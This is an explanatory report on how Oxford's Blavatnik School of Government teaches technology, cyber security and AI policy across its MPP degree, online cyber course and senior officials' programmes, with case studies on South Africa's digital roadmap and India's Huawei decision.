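# How Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government Teaches Technology and AI Policy

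## The School and the place of technology in its master's degree

The Blavatnik School of Government is the University of Oxford's public policy school. It teaches people who work in government or want to, and its staff also do research and advise governments. The School was founded in 2010, with Ngaire Woods as founding dean, and admitted its first 38 master's students in 2012, according to its profile of itself in the business magazine B4. In the same profile, the School describes its mission as "improving the quality of government and public policymaking worldwide". By 2024 the yearly intake had grown to 150 students from more than 50 countries, according to *Five reasons to study public policy at Oxford*, the School's article for prospective applicants.

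The School teaches mainly through a master's degree and executive education. The Master of Public Policy (MPP) is a one-year, full-time professional degree in Oxford, with exams, essays and a final report. The University of Oxford's *Course Information Sheet for entry in 2026-27* lists the fee for 2026–27 as £54,450. Executive education consists of short, non-degree courses for people already in responsible posts, and some of these courses cover technology. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Digital, Cyber and AI* page advertised an eight-week online course in cyber security in 2025, and in August 2026 the School announced a programme on leading AI projects. People who sign up for those courses have already decided that they need the subject, whereas MPP students come to study government in general, and how much technology they study depends largely on what they choose.

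### The case method

Both the degree and the executive courses rely on the case method. Students read about a real situation before class, take the part of the decision-maker, weigh the alternatives and argue for a course of action. The University of Oxford's admissions page for 2027–28 entry, *Master of Public Policy (MPP)*, describes decisions "under pressure, often with limited information and competing priorities". The method has a long history in law and business schools (Vibhuti Gour, a case writer at the School, in *Where in the world do we draw our leadership lessons from?*), and the School has been adapting it for public policy. Karthik Ramanna, one of its leading case teachers, came from Harvard Business School (Blavatnik School of Government brochure, 2026). Emily Jones runs the School's Case Centre on Public Leadership, which produces written cases, simulations and role-plays.

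This way of teaching makes it hard to judge the degree by its module titles, because a teacher can have the whole class discuss a failed government database or a ransomware attack in a module on politics. But a class can argue well about whether a minister should have bought a system and still learn little about how the system works, unless the case writer has explained it.

### The degree, term by term

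Teaching and the final report together take 50 weeks, starting in late September. The Blavatnik School of Government presents its 2025–26 curriculum outline as an example because the content changes from year to year.

In the first term every student takes three modules. Policy Challenge I starts during the two-week induction with case discussions, a team exercise and a policy exercise on what a "world better governed" would mean. The rest of the term is on negotiation. Foundations covers moral and political philosophy for officials. Economics for Public Policy aims to teach students to assess economists' advice critically, and covers markets, taxation and how to choose between competing projects.

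Three more core modules follow in the second term. The Politics of Policymaking examines how actors and institutions shape what governments can do. Law and Public Policy covers law as both a limit on policymakers and a tool they can use, and Evidence in Public Policy covers how officials gather, assess and use evidence.

In the third term students choose two option modules, the specialist part of the degree, and all take Policy Challenge II. In this simulation they must turn an ideal policy into one that could survive interest groups and international negotiation. In earlier years students played the British government, the EU and the German car industry in simulated Brexit talks. Students also take four short, intensive Applied Policy modules during the year. Past subjects include crisis management, election campaigning, public budgeting, private finance and "governing for the future".

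The year ends with the Policy Report, a 4,500-word paper on a question the student chooses, written over at least six weeks. The student either takes a placement with an outside organisation or does a desk study with light supervision.

No core module has technology in its title, and the School's one-paragraph descriptions of the core modules do not mention it. This is weak evidence about what happens in class, because the descriptions omit the reading lists and case titles that would settle the matter. AI may well come up in Law or in Foundations. But the outline does show that the required part of the degree has no module dedicated to technology.

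The Policy Report gives students the most room to work on technology in the master's degree. The Blavatnik School of Government lists 113 organisations that hosted students for placements or desk research in 2025, including Google DeepMind, the Centre for AI Governance, the British communications regulator Ofcom and Public Digital, a consultancy on digital government. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology praised a student's "very impressive and detailed research". However, the School does not give the reports' topics, and a student placed at a technology company may not have written about technology.

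### Technology options, past and present

An older source gives a more exact picture. The Blavatnik School of Government's *MPP Student Handbook 2017-2018* (2017) contains the 18 options that ran in the third term of 2017. Two were plainly about technology: "Big Data as a Tool for Policy Making" and "Governing in a Digital Age". Most options had a cap of 12 students per class, and an option might not run at all with fewer than six. Students ranked their preferences and the School moved some of them when a class filled up, so even a keen student could not count on a place. The handbook also has the assessment for each part of the course:

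| Component | Assessment in 2017–18 |
|---|---|
| Policy Challenge I | In-class assessment |
| Foundations | 2,000-word essay and an exam of 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Economics for Public Policy | Three-hour exam |
| The Politics of Policymaking | 1,500-word paper and an exam of 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Law and Public Policy | Two-hour exam |
| Evidence and Public Policy | 2,000-word paper |
| Each option module | 1,500-word paper |
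| Each Applied Policy module | Short exercise, pass or fail |
| Policy Challenge II | Written work and a presentation |
| Summer Project (now the Policy Report) | Report of up to 4,500 words |

These rules are historical, and the School may have changed any of them. The University of Oxford's current sheet lists only exams, open-book assessments, essays and practical tests in class.

That sheet also lists options from "previous years", including cybersecurity, big data and governing in a digital age. Nearly the whole list matches the one in the 2017–18 handbook, down to sustainable nutrition and "legal and illegal politics", with cybersecurity added, so it looks like an old list updated once. The School's own outline for 2025–26 lists cybersecurity among past options but not the other two, though it ends with "and so on". Cybersecurity, which Ciaran Martin teaches, is therefore the only technology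 option there is good evidence the School has offered recently.

No public list of options or Applied Policy modules for 2023 to 2026 appears to name both a digital or AI module and its convenor. The closest source is an undated DNSRF notice, *Emily teaches a session on Internet architecture and governance*, about a guest session on a School course called "Statecraft and Cyberspace". It lists Roxana Radu and Martin as the teachers but does not state whether the course is part of the MPP.

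Some technology teaching happens outside the listed modules. Aaron Maniam, who teaches on the MPP, also convenes a digital "thematic cluster", according to his University of Oxford profile, *Dr Aaron Maniam*. Four students who entered in 2023 won the UK Cyber 9/12 Strategy Challenge, a competition in which teams advise on a fictional cyber attack. *Team Resilience and the UK Cyber 9/12 Strategy Challenge*, by Ahmadova, Beh and colleagues, calls the cluster's teaching on technology and AI "crucial" to the team's strategy. The School does not say whether the sessions carry marks or how many students attend. In February 2026 it also announced a partnership with Harvey, a legal AI company, to support research and teaching on AI in legal and public institutions, but the announcement does not tie the partnership to a particular MPP module.

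### Two students, one degree

Two hypothetical students enter together, and one takes every technology component on offer while the other takes none. All their choices come from the School's recent lists, and the paper lengths come from the 2017–18 rules.

For two terms the two students have nearly the same timetable, with the same core modules, cases and exams. The first also goes to the digital cluster sessions, enters the cyber competition and attends events with visiting technology executives, which the second skips. One such visitor was Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who spoke with students in 2024–25. When they pick Applied Policy modules, the first student finds nothing obviously digital among the past subjects and chooses "governing for the future" as the closest match. The second takes public budgeting and private finance.

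The two students take different courses in the third term. The first takes cybersecurity, and a digital government option too if one runs that year. The second takes economic development and taxing business. Over the summer, one writes a report at Google DeepMind and the other at the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's fiscal watchdog, which also hosted a student in 2025.

The first student could submit up to 7,500 words on technology: two option papers of 1,500 words each and a report of 4,500. With only one technology option available, the maximum falls to 6,000. The second student need not submit any beyond what a core teacher sets, and would receive the same degree. If the old cap still applied, a single class of 12 would hold 8 per cent of an intake of 150.

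### Should technology be compulsory?

The School's design is based on the assumption that a good official needs broad training first and a specialism second. Others have built courses on a different assumption, and the disagreement is more visible in those courses than in open debate.

*Teaching Public Service in the Digital Age* is a project that provides free teaching materials on digital government for general degrees in public policy and public administration, such as the MPP. Its *Everything you need to teach digital-era public service* offers an eight-unit syllabus that any lecturer may adapt, and reports that more than 100 universities use it. In 2026 the project was also preparing a syllabus on AI in government, and in July it ran a two-hour session for lecturers with no technical background. Such materials and training remove one practical objection to a compulsory module, that a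 policy school would have to hire computer scientists to teach it. They do not show that the module should be compulsory, since a school can use the same eight units for an elective. The project's figures, including its count of more than 40,000 learners, measure reach rather than what those learners can now do.

Cambridge went further with an MPhil in Digital Policy, which starts in October 2026. Its Bennett School of Public Policy opened applications in November 2025. Two of the degree's six core modules, "Using Digital and AI Technologies in the Public Sector" and "Governance for Responsible AI", concern AI directly. According to the Bennett School's *Curriculum*, each module has two hours of teaching a week for eight weeks and counts for 10 per cent of the final mark, so the two AI modules make up 32 hours of teaching and a fifth of the mark. A dissertation counts for 40 per cent. Students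 also take a module on data science in the programming languages R and Python, which includes how to use generative AI but does not count towards the mark.

An Oxford MPP student has no such guarantee. Still, Cambridge is a weaker argument for making AI compulsory than it first appears, because the students who must study it there have chosen a degree in digital policy. Cambridge's general MPhil in Public Policy would be a fairer comparison with the MPP. Cambridge has made the subject a specialism with its own degree. The subject is also optional elsewhere in Oxford. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Artificial Intelligence for Policymaking* is an option on a master's course in another department, and nothing on its page suggests that MPP students can take it.

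The University's reason for a broad curriculum, however, is that policy problems keep getting more complex, so leaders must be able to draw on several specialist fields. For example, an official deciding whether the police should use facial recognition needs to know some law and ethics, judge the evidence and anticipate who will oppose the decision, and a module on how the software works would not teach these things.

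*AI and the MPP*, by the MPP student David Morrow, shows the argument in use. Morrow wrote it in response to a talk at the School by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and James Manyika, then at the McKinsey Global Institute. Morrow was only in the fourth week of term but could already apply ideas from class. Foundations had introduced the question of what governments should aim for, and so what a society wants AI to do. Economics had covered comparative advantage, the theory that countries gain from trade when each concentrates on what it does relatively well. If people and AI systems divide work in the same way, output could rise a great deal, but some people would lose, as some do from trade.

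The third idea, from Policy Challenge, was "thin political markets". These are policy areas where a few interested parties make the decisions, because the questions are technical, the public pays little attention and the firms have the expertise. Morrow uses the idea against Schmidt's suggestion that regulators should rename themselves departments of "Regulation and Growth", and asks how they would then stand up to technology companies when they had failed to stand up to the banks.

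It is a good question, and it came out of a general education within weeks. But the idea of thin political markets is also an argument against the generalist design. If regulators lose because the firms hold the expertise, then officials who recognise the problem but cannot understand a technical claim still depend on the firms. Morrow's AI material also came from an evening talk, not a module.

Daniel Shin Un Kang, an MPP graduate who became a technology founder and investor, published *3 big questions to prepare leaders for the age of artificial intelligence* in October 2025. It starts from forecasts by people at leading AI companies that AI will be far better than any human at every cognitive task within two to ten years. If they are right, there is no point looking for tasks that only people can do, so Kang asks which roles must stay human whatever machines can do. Kang's answer is accountability,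 because people bear the consequences of decisions and someone has to answer for them. American law already requires chief executives to certify their company's accounts personally, and engineers put their own seal on major building designs. Kang concludes that "we cannot sign off on decisions we do not understand".

Kang then argues that AI makes general knowledge less valuable. Kang suggests that AI might improve an average person's work by 90 per cent and an expert's a hundredfold, so universities should cultivate depth, along with people who can run AI-assisted work across several fields. Kang gives no source for these figures, and they are best read as illustrations. If AI lets amateurs do what experts used to do, one could equally conclude that generalists gain. The argument from accountability is stronger and does not depend on the figures, but it leaves open how much understanding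 is enough. A chief executive who signs the accounts is rarely an accountant, but has to know enough to question one. Much of the dispute over the MPP is about whether six core modules without technology in their titles give officials that level of understanding.

The suggestions in Kang's essay concern teaching methods and do not include a compulsory AI module. Students could write a two-page policy brief without AI and defend it under questioning, or handle a simulated crisis using as much AI as they like. A school that already teaches with cases could do both without changing which modules it offers.

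Electives attract students who are already interested in the subject, and the officials who most need it may avoid it. The four students in the cyber competition were not cyber specialists, but the School says a passion for technology brought them together. In 2017–18 the School advised students to choose the Applied Policy modules where they had the least experience and confidence, having designed these modules for non-experts. A short pass-or-fail module on AI, required of everyone, would fit that approach and take less time from other subjects than a seventh term-long core module. This seems the most sensible compromise, although neither side has published a comparison of how graduates with and without such teaching perform in office.

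### South Africa's digital roadmap

The School's best-known example of technology policy by its graduates comes from South Africa. In May 2025 the Presidency, the communications department and the Treasury launched a Roadmap for the Digital Transformation of Government. Its four parts are digital identity, data exchange, digital payments and digital services, and the government expects to complete them in 2030, according to *Develop and implement a Digital Transformation Roadmap for South Africa* (2025), a progress tracker by the business association BLSA.

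Two MPP alumni had central roles. Saul Musker, Director of Strategy in the President's office, helped lead the conceptual work, and Melvyn Lubega became head of the new Digital Services Unit, which oversees delivery. Maniam, who took the MPP in the same year as Lubega, co-chaired the international panel that advised on the strategy. The School reported all this in a news item published in the week of the launch.

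The link to teaching is much weaker. Maniam says in the item that digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as identity and payments) "features strongly in the School's technology offerings", and Lubega speaks of "taking what we've learned and using it", but neither names a module, a case or an idea from class that changed the roadmap. The School lists Musker as MPP 2018. The handbook from about that time, for 2017–18, let students skip both technology options, and the item does not say whether Musker or Lubega took one. People who go on to run strategy for a president might have done so without the degree. Musker gives the network of alumni and staff as much weight as the experience of studying at the School, and the network is easier to see in this case because three people with the same degree ended up working on the same policy.

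## The cyber security course for leaders without technical training

Outside the MPP, the School teaches cyber security to working managers in an eight-week online course, *Cyber Security Fundamentals for Leadership*. The course is for decision-makers in any sector and requires no technical background, according to the School's brochure of the same name. The 2026 course started on 1 June and cost £855. The School releases recorded lessons weekly, and participants hand in their work by Sunday evening. They also join the course director, Ciaran Martin, for two live 90-minute classes.

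The course grew out of Cyber Security for Public Leadership, which the School and the education company Pearson launched in 2022, with a first intake that August. Martin directed the earlier course with Noran Fouad, who researches how governments handle cyber security, and it was the School's fourth online course with Pearson, according to the School's launch announcement. *Cyber Security for Public Leadership*, a listing on the careers site Prospects, gives the fee as £1,740, about twice the 2026 price, and advises people who have a technical background and deal directly with cyber threats not to apply.

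The live classes are the main addition. According to the December 2024 module guide, *Cyber Security for Public Leadership* (Blavatnik School of Government, 2024), the course had "no live elements" and participants should expect three to five hours of work a week. The titles of the first seven modules are the same in both versions.

### The eight modules

The 2026 brochure has only a sentence or two on each module, so most of the tasks below come from the 2024 guide. The School may have changed some of them since.

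The course starts with the harm that attacks cause. Participants analyse a real incident, think about what has happened in their own organisation and discuss what they would change. An official should then be able to work out which services would stop in an attack and who would suffer. An example in *Cyber Realism in a Time of War* (Martin, 2022) shows why this is harder than it sounds. In 2021 criminals much less capable than a state's hackers attacked the office network of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and the company itself then switched off the fuel supply to the eastern United States.

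The second module covers how technology works and how people misuse it, and participants research available hacking tools. On its web page for the 2024 intakes, the Blavatnik School of Government listed phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files), malicious software, and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic. After a week, an official can reasonably expect to follow a briefing from technical staff and notice when an answer makes no sense, but not to know how to stop these attacks.

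In week three, participants study an interview with an ethical hacker, who breaks into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. They also study the threat from foreign states and ask who would want to attack their own organisation. The answers should differ for a town council and a defence ministry, and an official who has done the exercise should be able to explain why the two need different defences.

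Week four covers those defences. Participants analyse a recent case from a public authority and write a security strategy for a new authority, using a real organisation as the model. Afterwards, they should be able to set priorities for their own organisation and discuss them with its technical staff. The first live class is on the Friday of that week, and the following week is free.

The fifth module is a three-part incident exercise in which the participant plays a senior executive whose organisation has just been hacked. Afterwards, an official should know which decisions will come up first and which of them technical staff cannot make alone. The Blavatnik School calls this a "live exercise" on its current course page, but there is no live class that week, so participants probably do it on their own. If so, they can practise making decisions but not arguing about them with a lawyer, a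 press officer and a head of IT who want different things.

In week six, the course moves from the organisation to the state. Participants study how a government can encourage competition among technology companies while regulating them for security, using Britain as the example. They then research another country's policies. An official should be able to compare the two countries' policies and say what the rules require of an organisation like theirs.

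The seventh module is about war and international crises. Participants discuss "cyber realism" through an article by a faculty member. The brochure omits the title, but the article is almost certainly Martin's essay, published a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In it, Martin argues that cyber attacks can disrupt, rob and spy on an enemy but cannot do what missiles and soldiers do. An anonymous American official had suggested that hackers could make Russian trains "fall off the track". Martin answers that sabotaged signals should make trains stop, and that usually only a handful of states can sabotage signals at all.

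The essay gives leaders four things to consider before they order or predict a cyber attack. Complex operations take time, skill and luck. Easy ones, such as taking down a government website, rarely change an enemy's mind. A serious attack on a power grid would be an obvious escalation, because everyone would know who did it. Western governments also have ethical limits, for example on attacking hospitals. Martin still supported high alert, because a Russian attack on Ukraine could spread by accident and Russian criminals could act for the state. An attack did spread this way in 2017, at a cost of about $10 billion. After this module, an official should be able to prepare for disruption in a crisis without expecting a catastrophe.

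The eighth week, which starts on 27 July, is for the final assignment.

### What it takes to pass

| Work | Week | Share of the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Two multiple-choice quizzes | 2 and 7 | 10% |
| Three discussions, graded by the course facilitator | 1, 3 and 6 | 15% |
| Recorded presentation and written response to a scenario | 4 and 5 | 25% |
| Final project | 8 | 50% |

The pass mark is 75 per cent, and the project carries half the marks. A participant with full marks on everything else, which few will have, still needs 50 per cent on the project. One who averages 80 per cent before the project needs 70 per cent on it, and one who averages 60 per cent needs 90. The project therefore decides most results, so it is odd that the brochure has two versions of it.

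According to the section on assessment, participants "produce a cyber strategy", but according to the module list they write a critical incident review, with lessons from the course and recommendations for national policy. The 2024 guide and the current course page both include the review, so the strategy may be a recent change or a mistake. A strategy sets out what an organisation will do and pay for, while a review explains what went wrong in one case. A hospital manager would probably find the strategy more useful, and a ministry official the review.

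Those who pass get a certificate. Under the 2024 rules it did not show the score, so an employer could tell that the holder had reached 75 per cent, but not whether they had done better on the quizzes or the strategy.

### Martin's years in government

Ciaran Martin set up the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ that helps the country defend itself against cyber attacks, and ran it from 2016 until he joined the School in September 2020. He was a career civil servant with a history degree, according to Computer Weekly's interview *Ciaran Martin* (2025), so he has himself been a leader who depended on technical staff.

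In the interview Martin describes the NCSC as a move "from secret to open, and passive to active". GCHQ had always protected military and intelligence secrets, but it could not protect a whole economy in secret. It had to talk to ordinary companies and give them advice they could use. Martin also thinks that years of warnings about catastrophe were "a bit infantilising", because managers who hear that a threat is enormous assume the government will deal with it. The course fits that view well, since it starts with the participant's own organisation and leaves war until week seven.

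The incident exercise also reflects Martin's own experience. When he arrived at GCHQ in 2014, its tiny press office mostly dealt with local media. It was soon taking calls from *The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* about the Snowden leaks, which had exposed mass surveillance by the American and British agencies. In 2017 he managed the response to a North Korean attack that disrupted the National Health Service. The Blavatnik School of Government recounts both episodes in its profile of Martin and adds that he has since run workshops for MPP students on crises and press conferences. He also teaches on the residential programmes for senior officials.

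Martin first met MPP students as a guest speaker while he was still at the NCSC. The government was then being criticised as "too soft on China" over Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and he was used to answering that criticism when the students raised it. Some students also argued, "in a highly articulate way", for the Chinese view of the internet, and he found their questions much harder. In the online course, the discussion forums and two live classes come closest to this kind of exchange with an international class.

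After he joined the School, Martin worked on a cybersecurity module for the MPP. The profile, from about 2022, calls it an Applied Policy module, but the School's 2025–26 outline lists cybersecurity among the longer third-term options. Martin may have expanded the short module, or there may have been two. The School has not published a syllabus for either, so the online course is the best available guide to how he teaches the subject, although MPP students have more time together in person.

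### Research on protecting AI systems

Martin also co-directs the Oxford Programme for Cyber and Technology Policy with Brianna Rosen, a researcher at the School. The School announced the programme in February 2025. Its first project is on how governments and leading AI companies can prevent the theft of advanced AI systems. The funder, Open Philanthropy, recommended a gift of $264,666 over two years.

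The project builds on work by RAND, an American research institute, which has proposed security levels for AI companies. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Oxford Programme for Cyber and Technology Policy*, the researchers will estimate what each level would cost to reach, study which incentives inside the companies help or hinder this, and work out how far governments need to intervene. They then plan to write a report for policymakers. The programme also holds public seminars, whose speakers have included the head of the NCSC and the national security lead at OpenAI.

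Jen Easterly, who used to run America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is the clearest link from the programme to teaching. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's announcement, she had already contributed to classes at the School when she joined as a Visiting Fellow of Practice in June 2025, and her new role included teaching on AI security. Martin said she had "proved a smash hit with our students". The announcement does not name the classes or mention the online course, and it is not evidence that students have studied the research on AI theft. Martin could still bring that research into any class he teaches.

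### AI and the balance between attack and defence

The brochure's outline of the online course does not mention AI, an omission that matters more now than it would have in 2022. By May 2026, a preview version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had helped find 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser alone, compared with 22 found by an earlier Claude model, according to *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

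The classes may still cover AI. The live sessions are for topical cases and questions, Martin often speaks about AI in public, and the recorded lessons may include it under another heading. But the outline doesn't show whether AI gets a whole lesson or only a brief discussion in a live session.

Martin had already set out his own view in June 2025, in *Does the digital security equilibrium hold under AI?* (Martin, 2025). He starts by giving three reasons why cyber attacks have not caused the catastrophe that people predicted for years.

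The first is that societies rarely leave human safety entirely to computers. When Britain's air traffic control system failed in August 2023, the planes in the air landed safely because crews and controllers had backup communications and the crews could fly manually. Healthcare is the exception. *The Digital Security Equilibrium*, the Blavatnik School of Government's longer version of the essay, cites an estimate that ransomware attacks killed between 42 and 67 American Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Martin thinks this part of the balance can survive AI if governments insist on systems that people can override.

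The second reason is that only a few states have had the most destructive tools, and those states think about retaliation before using them. Martin worries most about this one because AI makes attacks cheaper and easier. Terrorist groups that have long wanted such tools might get them, and they may not care about retaliation. If he is right, the third module needs to cover more possible attackers than it did in 2022.

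The third reason is that defenders can use the same tools as attackers. Both scan the internet for systems with known weaknesses, attackers to break in and defenders to warn the owners. Martin expects this to remain true with AI if governments keep their own experts and the private security industry thrives. He has an interest in the second condition, since he chairs the British arm of the security company CyberCX and is a managing director at the investment firm Paladin Capital. The argument is still reasonable, but as Martin acknowledges, a warning only helps if the owner acts on it.

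The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In April, after the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos, Martin said that AI's hacking abilities were growing even faster than people had thought. But he compared the model to a striker who scores freely against teams with no goalkeeper, because the test systems had no active defenders (The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic*). By September, according to Alexander Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. In November, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* carried a warning that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

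Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, has made the best case against Ciaran Martin's optimism. Alexander Martin reports that Chismon thinks attackers can use AI more freely because they know at once whether an attack has worked. Defenders often get no such signal, and they are working on live systems. A bad fix can cut off the staff's remote access or stop part of the business, which looks much like an attack to a board. So a person has to weigh each action and answer for it, which slows the defence.

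Most of the course remains relevant. Chismon still wants organisations to improve their security in the traditional way, and when AI models broke into real systems during tests in the summer of 2026, most got in by basic means such as exposed passwords. But the outline doesn't cover the decision Chismon describes about which defensive actions an AI system may take alone and which need a person's approval. The NCSC suggests judging each action partly by how much it could break and how easily staff could undo it. Making that decision is a job for the managers this course recruits, and practising it would fit easily into the incident exercise in week five.

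## Digital government in the programmes for senior officials

The online cyber security course is open to managers from any sector. The School also runs three leadership programmes only for public officials, with digital technology as one of several themes. The details below come from the School's 2025 brochure, *Public Leaders Programmes*.

| Programme | Who it is for | Length and place | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
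| Executive | Heads of a department, ministry, agency or multilateral organisation, or people about to take such a post within two years | 12 days in Oxford | £18,000 |
| Rising | Senior officials who could reach a top post in three to seven years | Six days in Oxford | £10,250 |
| In-country | Rising leaders from one country or institution, taught with a local partner | Two to six months, online and in their own country | To be confirmed |

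The fees for the two Oxford programmes include accommodation, meals and coaching. The Executive programme costs £1,500 a day and the Rising programme about £1,700, so the more junior officials pay more per day. Applicants to either programme submit a form, a CV and an organisational chart, and have a call with the School. The Executive programme also takes ministers and political appointees, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's page for applicants in May 2026.

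"Harness digital technology" is one of six themes in the brochure, alongside communication, bias in decision-making, negotiation, organisational effectiveness and integrity. The brochure has no timetable, but if each theme got equal time, technology would take two days of the Executive programme and one day of the Rising programme. Digital transformation is listed as a focus of the Executive programme but not of the Rising one. This is a little surprising, since officials a few years from the top often run digital projects.

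By August 2026, the Blavatnik School of Government was also advertising cybersecurity under this theme, including threats that AI has made worse, and the chance for executive participants to explore a topic relevant to their own organisation. The brochure mentions only 5G, but its descriptions are shorter, so the extra material may not be new. The August page gives no fee, and the £18,000 fee may have changed. Oxford's free course with UNESCO on AI in government belongs to the Saïd Business School, not the Blavatnik School.

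### India's decision on Huawei

The School teaches the digital theme through a case on the development of 5G mobile networks. It does not name the case, but the case is probably "To Huawei or not? The 5G decision in India", from July 2020. That case is in the School's collection, and according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Case Centre on Public Leadership*, the School uses its own cases in the executive programmes.

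The Blavatnik School of Government's *Case Centre resources* summarises a case set in 2019, when Aruna Sundararajan, India's senior civil servant for telecoms, had to advise a new government on whether to let Huawei supply the country's 5G equipment. Forecasts put the value of 5G to India at $1 trillion by 2035. Huawei's equipment was cheaper, faster and better than its competitors', and the company had already helped Indian operators expand their older networks. But several Western intelligence agencies suspected that Huawei would install "backdoors", hidden ways into the equipment, to let the Chinese government spy. India also had its own security worries about China.

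Other governments gave India no clear example to follow. The United States had banned Huawei's equipment and was pressing its allies to do the same, while Britain had signalled that it would keep doing business with the company. India's prime minister was due to meet the American president. The government also faced pressure at home. Sridharan reported in *5G trials* that the decision to let Huawei into India's 5G trials angered the Swadeshi Jagaran Manch, a group linked to the Hindu nationalist RSS. The group had already helped push the government out of a regional trade deal.

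India could ban Huawei, allow it without restrictions or allow it with restrictions. Eurasia Review's *5G* analysed these options and found the last the most feasible. A common restriction is to keep a risky supplier out of the network's core, which controls the network and directs its traffic, but allow its equipment elsewhere, such as on masts. But 5G ties the parts of a network together more closely than 4G did, so the United States and Australia thought the line between core and non-core had become too blurred to rely on. An official who chooses restrictions needs engineers who can say whether that line still exists in the network India is about to buy.

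Better engineering would also not remove the legal objection. In an article for the American think tank Brookings, Ananth Krishnan argues that most countries have laws limiting what a government can do to a company, but China does not. If he is right, equipment that is clean today might not stay that way, because the Chinese government could make demands of Huawei later. The argument for a ban then depends on how far India trusts the Chinese state, which cannot be settled by inspecting the equipment.

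The case takes one to two hours to teach. Its stated aims are to practise working with private companies when one side knows more than the other, and to build lasting partnerships. These skills are useful for a minister dealing with a telecoms supplier, but neither aim requires learning how a 5G network works.

The advice was soon out of date. In 2019 India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, still called Huawei a "telecom issue" and not a geopolitical one. India reconsidered after its soldiers clashed with Chinese troops in the Galwan Valley, on the disputed border, in June 2020, and by 2021 it had banned Huawei, according to the Institute of South Asian Studies (2023). The ban came through a procurement rule. In December 2020 ministers approved a committee to certify "trusted sources" of telecoms equipment and list the suppliers that operators could not use. The Week (2020) reported that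 observers widely saw this as a way to keep Chinese companies out. The committee was to have two members from industry and an independent expert, which would give the government some of the technical knowledge it had lacked.

### Roxana Radu on who makes the rules

Roxana Radu, an associate professor who teaches on the Public Leaders Programmes, has written about the same problem. Her 2021 article with Cedric Amon on 5G infrastructure, listed by the Blavatnik School of Government, contrasts "path dependency" with "risk-based approaches" in its title. Path dependency means that earlier choices make some later ones expensive. For example, an Indian operator with Huawei equipment in its older network may find it costly to switch supplier. A risk-based approach sets stricter rules where a failure or an attack would do more harm. An official who knows both ideas can ask how much of a supplier's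 equipment is already in place, and which parts would be most dangerous if a hostile party controlled them.

Most of Radu's work is about how governments and other bodies make rules for technology. Her book *Negotiating Internet Governance* (2019) grew out of work with diplomats in Geneva, and she has since written on national AI strategies, disinformation laws and the EU's attempt to run its own service for looking up internet addresses. She sits on the advisory group of the EU's cybersecurity agency and has chaired GigaNet, an academic network on internet governance, since January 2023, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Roxana Radu*. Her work is useful to officials because it shows where decisions are made. A ministry that wants to change how the internet works often has to negotiate abroad, and a national law may not be enough.

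### Aaron Maniam on skills inside government

Aaron Maniam is more concerned with whether a government has the staff to carry out its decisions. He was a civil servant in Singapore, where he set up the government's Centre for Strategic Futures and rose to deputy secretary at the communications ministry. He is now the School's Director of Digital Transformation Education. His School profile says he teaches on its executive programmes, but the 2025 brochure does not list him among the faculty for these three.

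His doctorate compared how tax and social policy agencies went digital in Estonia, New Zealand and Singapore, according to Para Limes. It led him to coin the term "in-skilling" for the opposite of outsourcing. In Governance Matters' *In-skilling Our Way to a Digital Government*, an interview from his time at the ministry, he says that projects went wrong when governments left most of the work to their suppliers, citing Estonia's social payments agency and a digital payroll for New Zealand's schools. Officials lacked the skills to monitor the companies properly, and some did not know what they were asking for.

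Maniam does not want governments to build everything themselves. He thinks a team of five or ten may be enough if it combines programmers and engineers with leaders who know enough about the technology to see where it is going. The team also needs people who can manage contracts for large digital projects, which, unlike a chair, can't be fully specified at the start because they change along the way. Before any of this, he thinks officials should ask whether the work is right to outsource, how critical it is, how specific it is to their agency and how they will measure success.

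He also has a rule for learning from outsiders. When other Singapore agencies asked his futures team for help, he made them supply two people for every one he lent, because otherwise they would have relied on his team forever. A ministry could apply a similar rule when it hires consultants.

By July 2026 he was applying the argument to AI. In *Public Goods of Public Service* (2026), a Canada School of Public Service talk, he said that the presence or absence of internal capacity separated the successful digital projects in his doctoral research from the failures. This is better evidence than a list of success stories because he compared projects that worked with ones that didn't. Still, all three countries are small and well-off, and a large federal state or a poor country might face other obstacles first.

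Maniam also warned in the talk that AI could make existing habits harder to change. He cited Conway's law, the idea that organisations design systems that copy their own lines of communication. If two departments never share information, a new AI system may simply make each of them faster at working alone. One of his examples shows how a better question can help. A Singapore agency wanted to speed up how it issued work passes to foreigners, but found the process was already 99 per cent efficient. Applicants struggled with bringing young children to the appointment, so the agency gave the children a corner with toys.

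Maniam's research team examined the AI strategies of 20 leading digital governments and found the same six kinds of "infrastructure" in all of them:

- hard infrastructure, such as data centres and cables
- laws and regulation
- people with the right skills
- a culture that allows experiments
- institutions that prepare for the future
- ways to involve citizens

The list is a sensible check for an official writing a strategy. But because it comes only from governments at the top of the ranking, it can't show that the six items caused their high rank. Governments at the bottom may have included the same six in their strategies.

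Maniam's 2024 essay, "Policy Skills for the 21st Century", appears among the essays on thinking about the future in a World Scientific book honouring Peter Ho, a former head of Singapore's civil service. In the interview, Maniam had already named some skills he expects to matter more, including planning for the long term, changing course quickly, and judging when government should lead and when it should leave a problem to communities.

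The other is *Raising Expectations*, a four-part documentary on AI that he launched in February 2026. He filmed it in Singapore, India, China, Brussels and Britain, and the people he talks to include farmers, teachers and rural health workers as well as engineers. According to the School's announcement, the episodes cover inequality, human and planetary health, misinformation, and what it means for AI to "think". The series is for a general audience and covers broader questions than his work on procurement.

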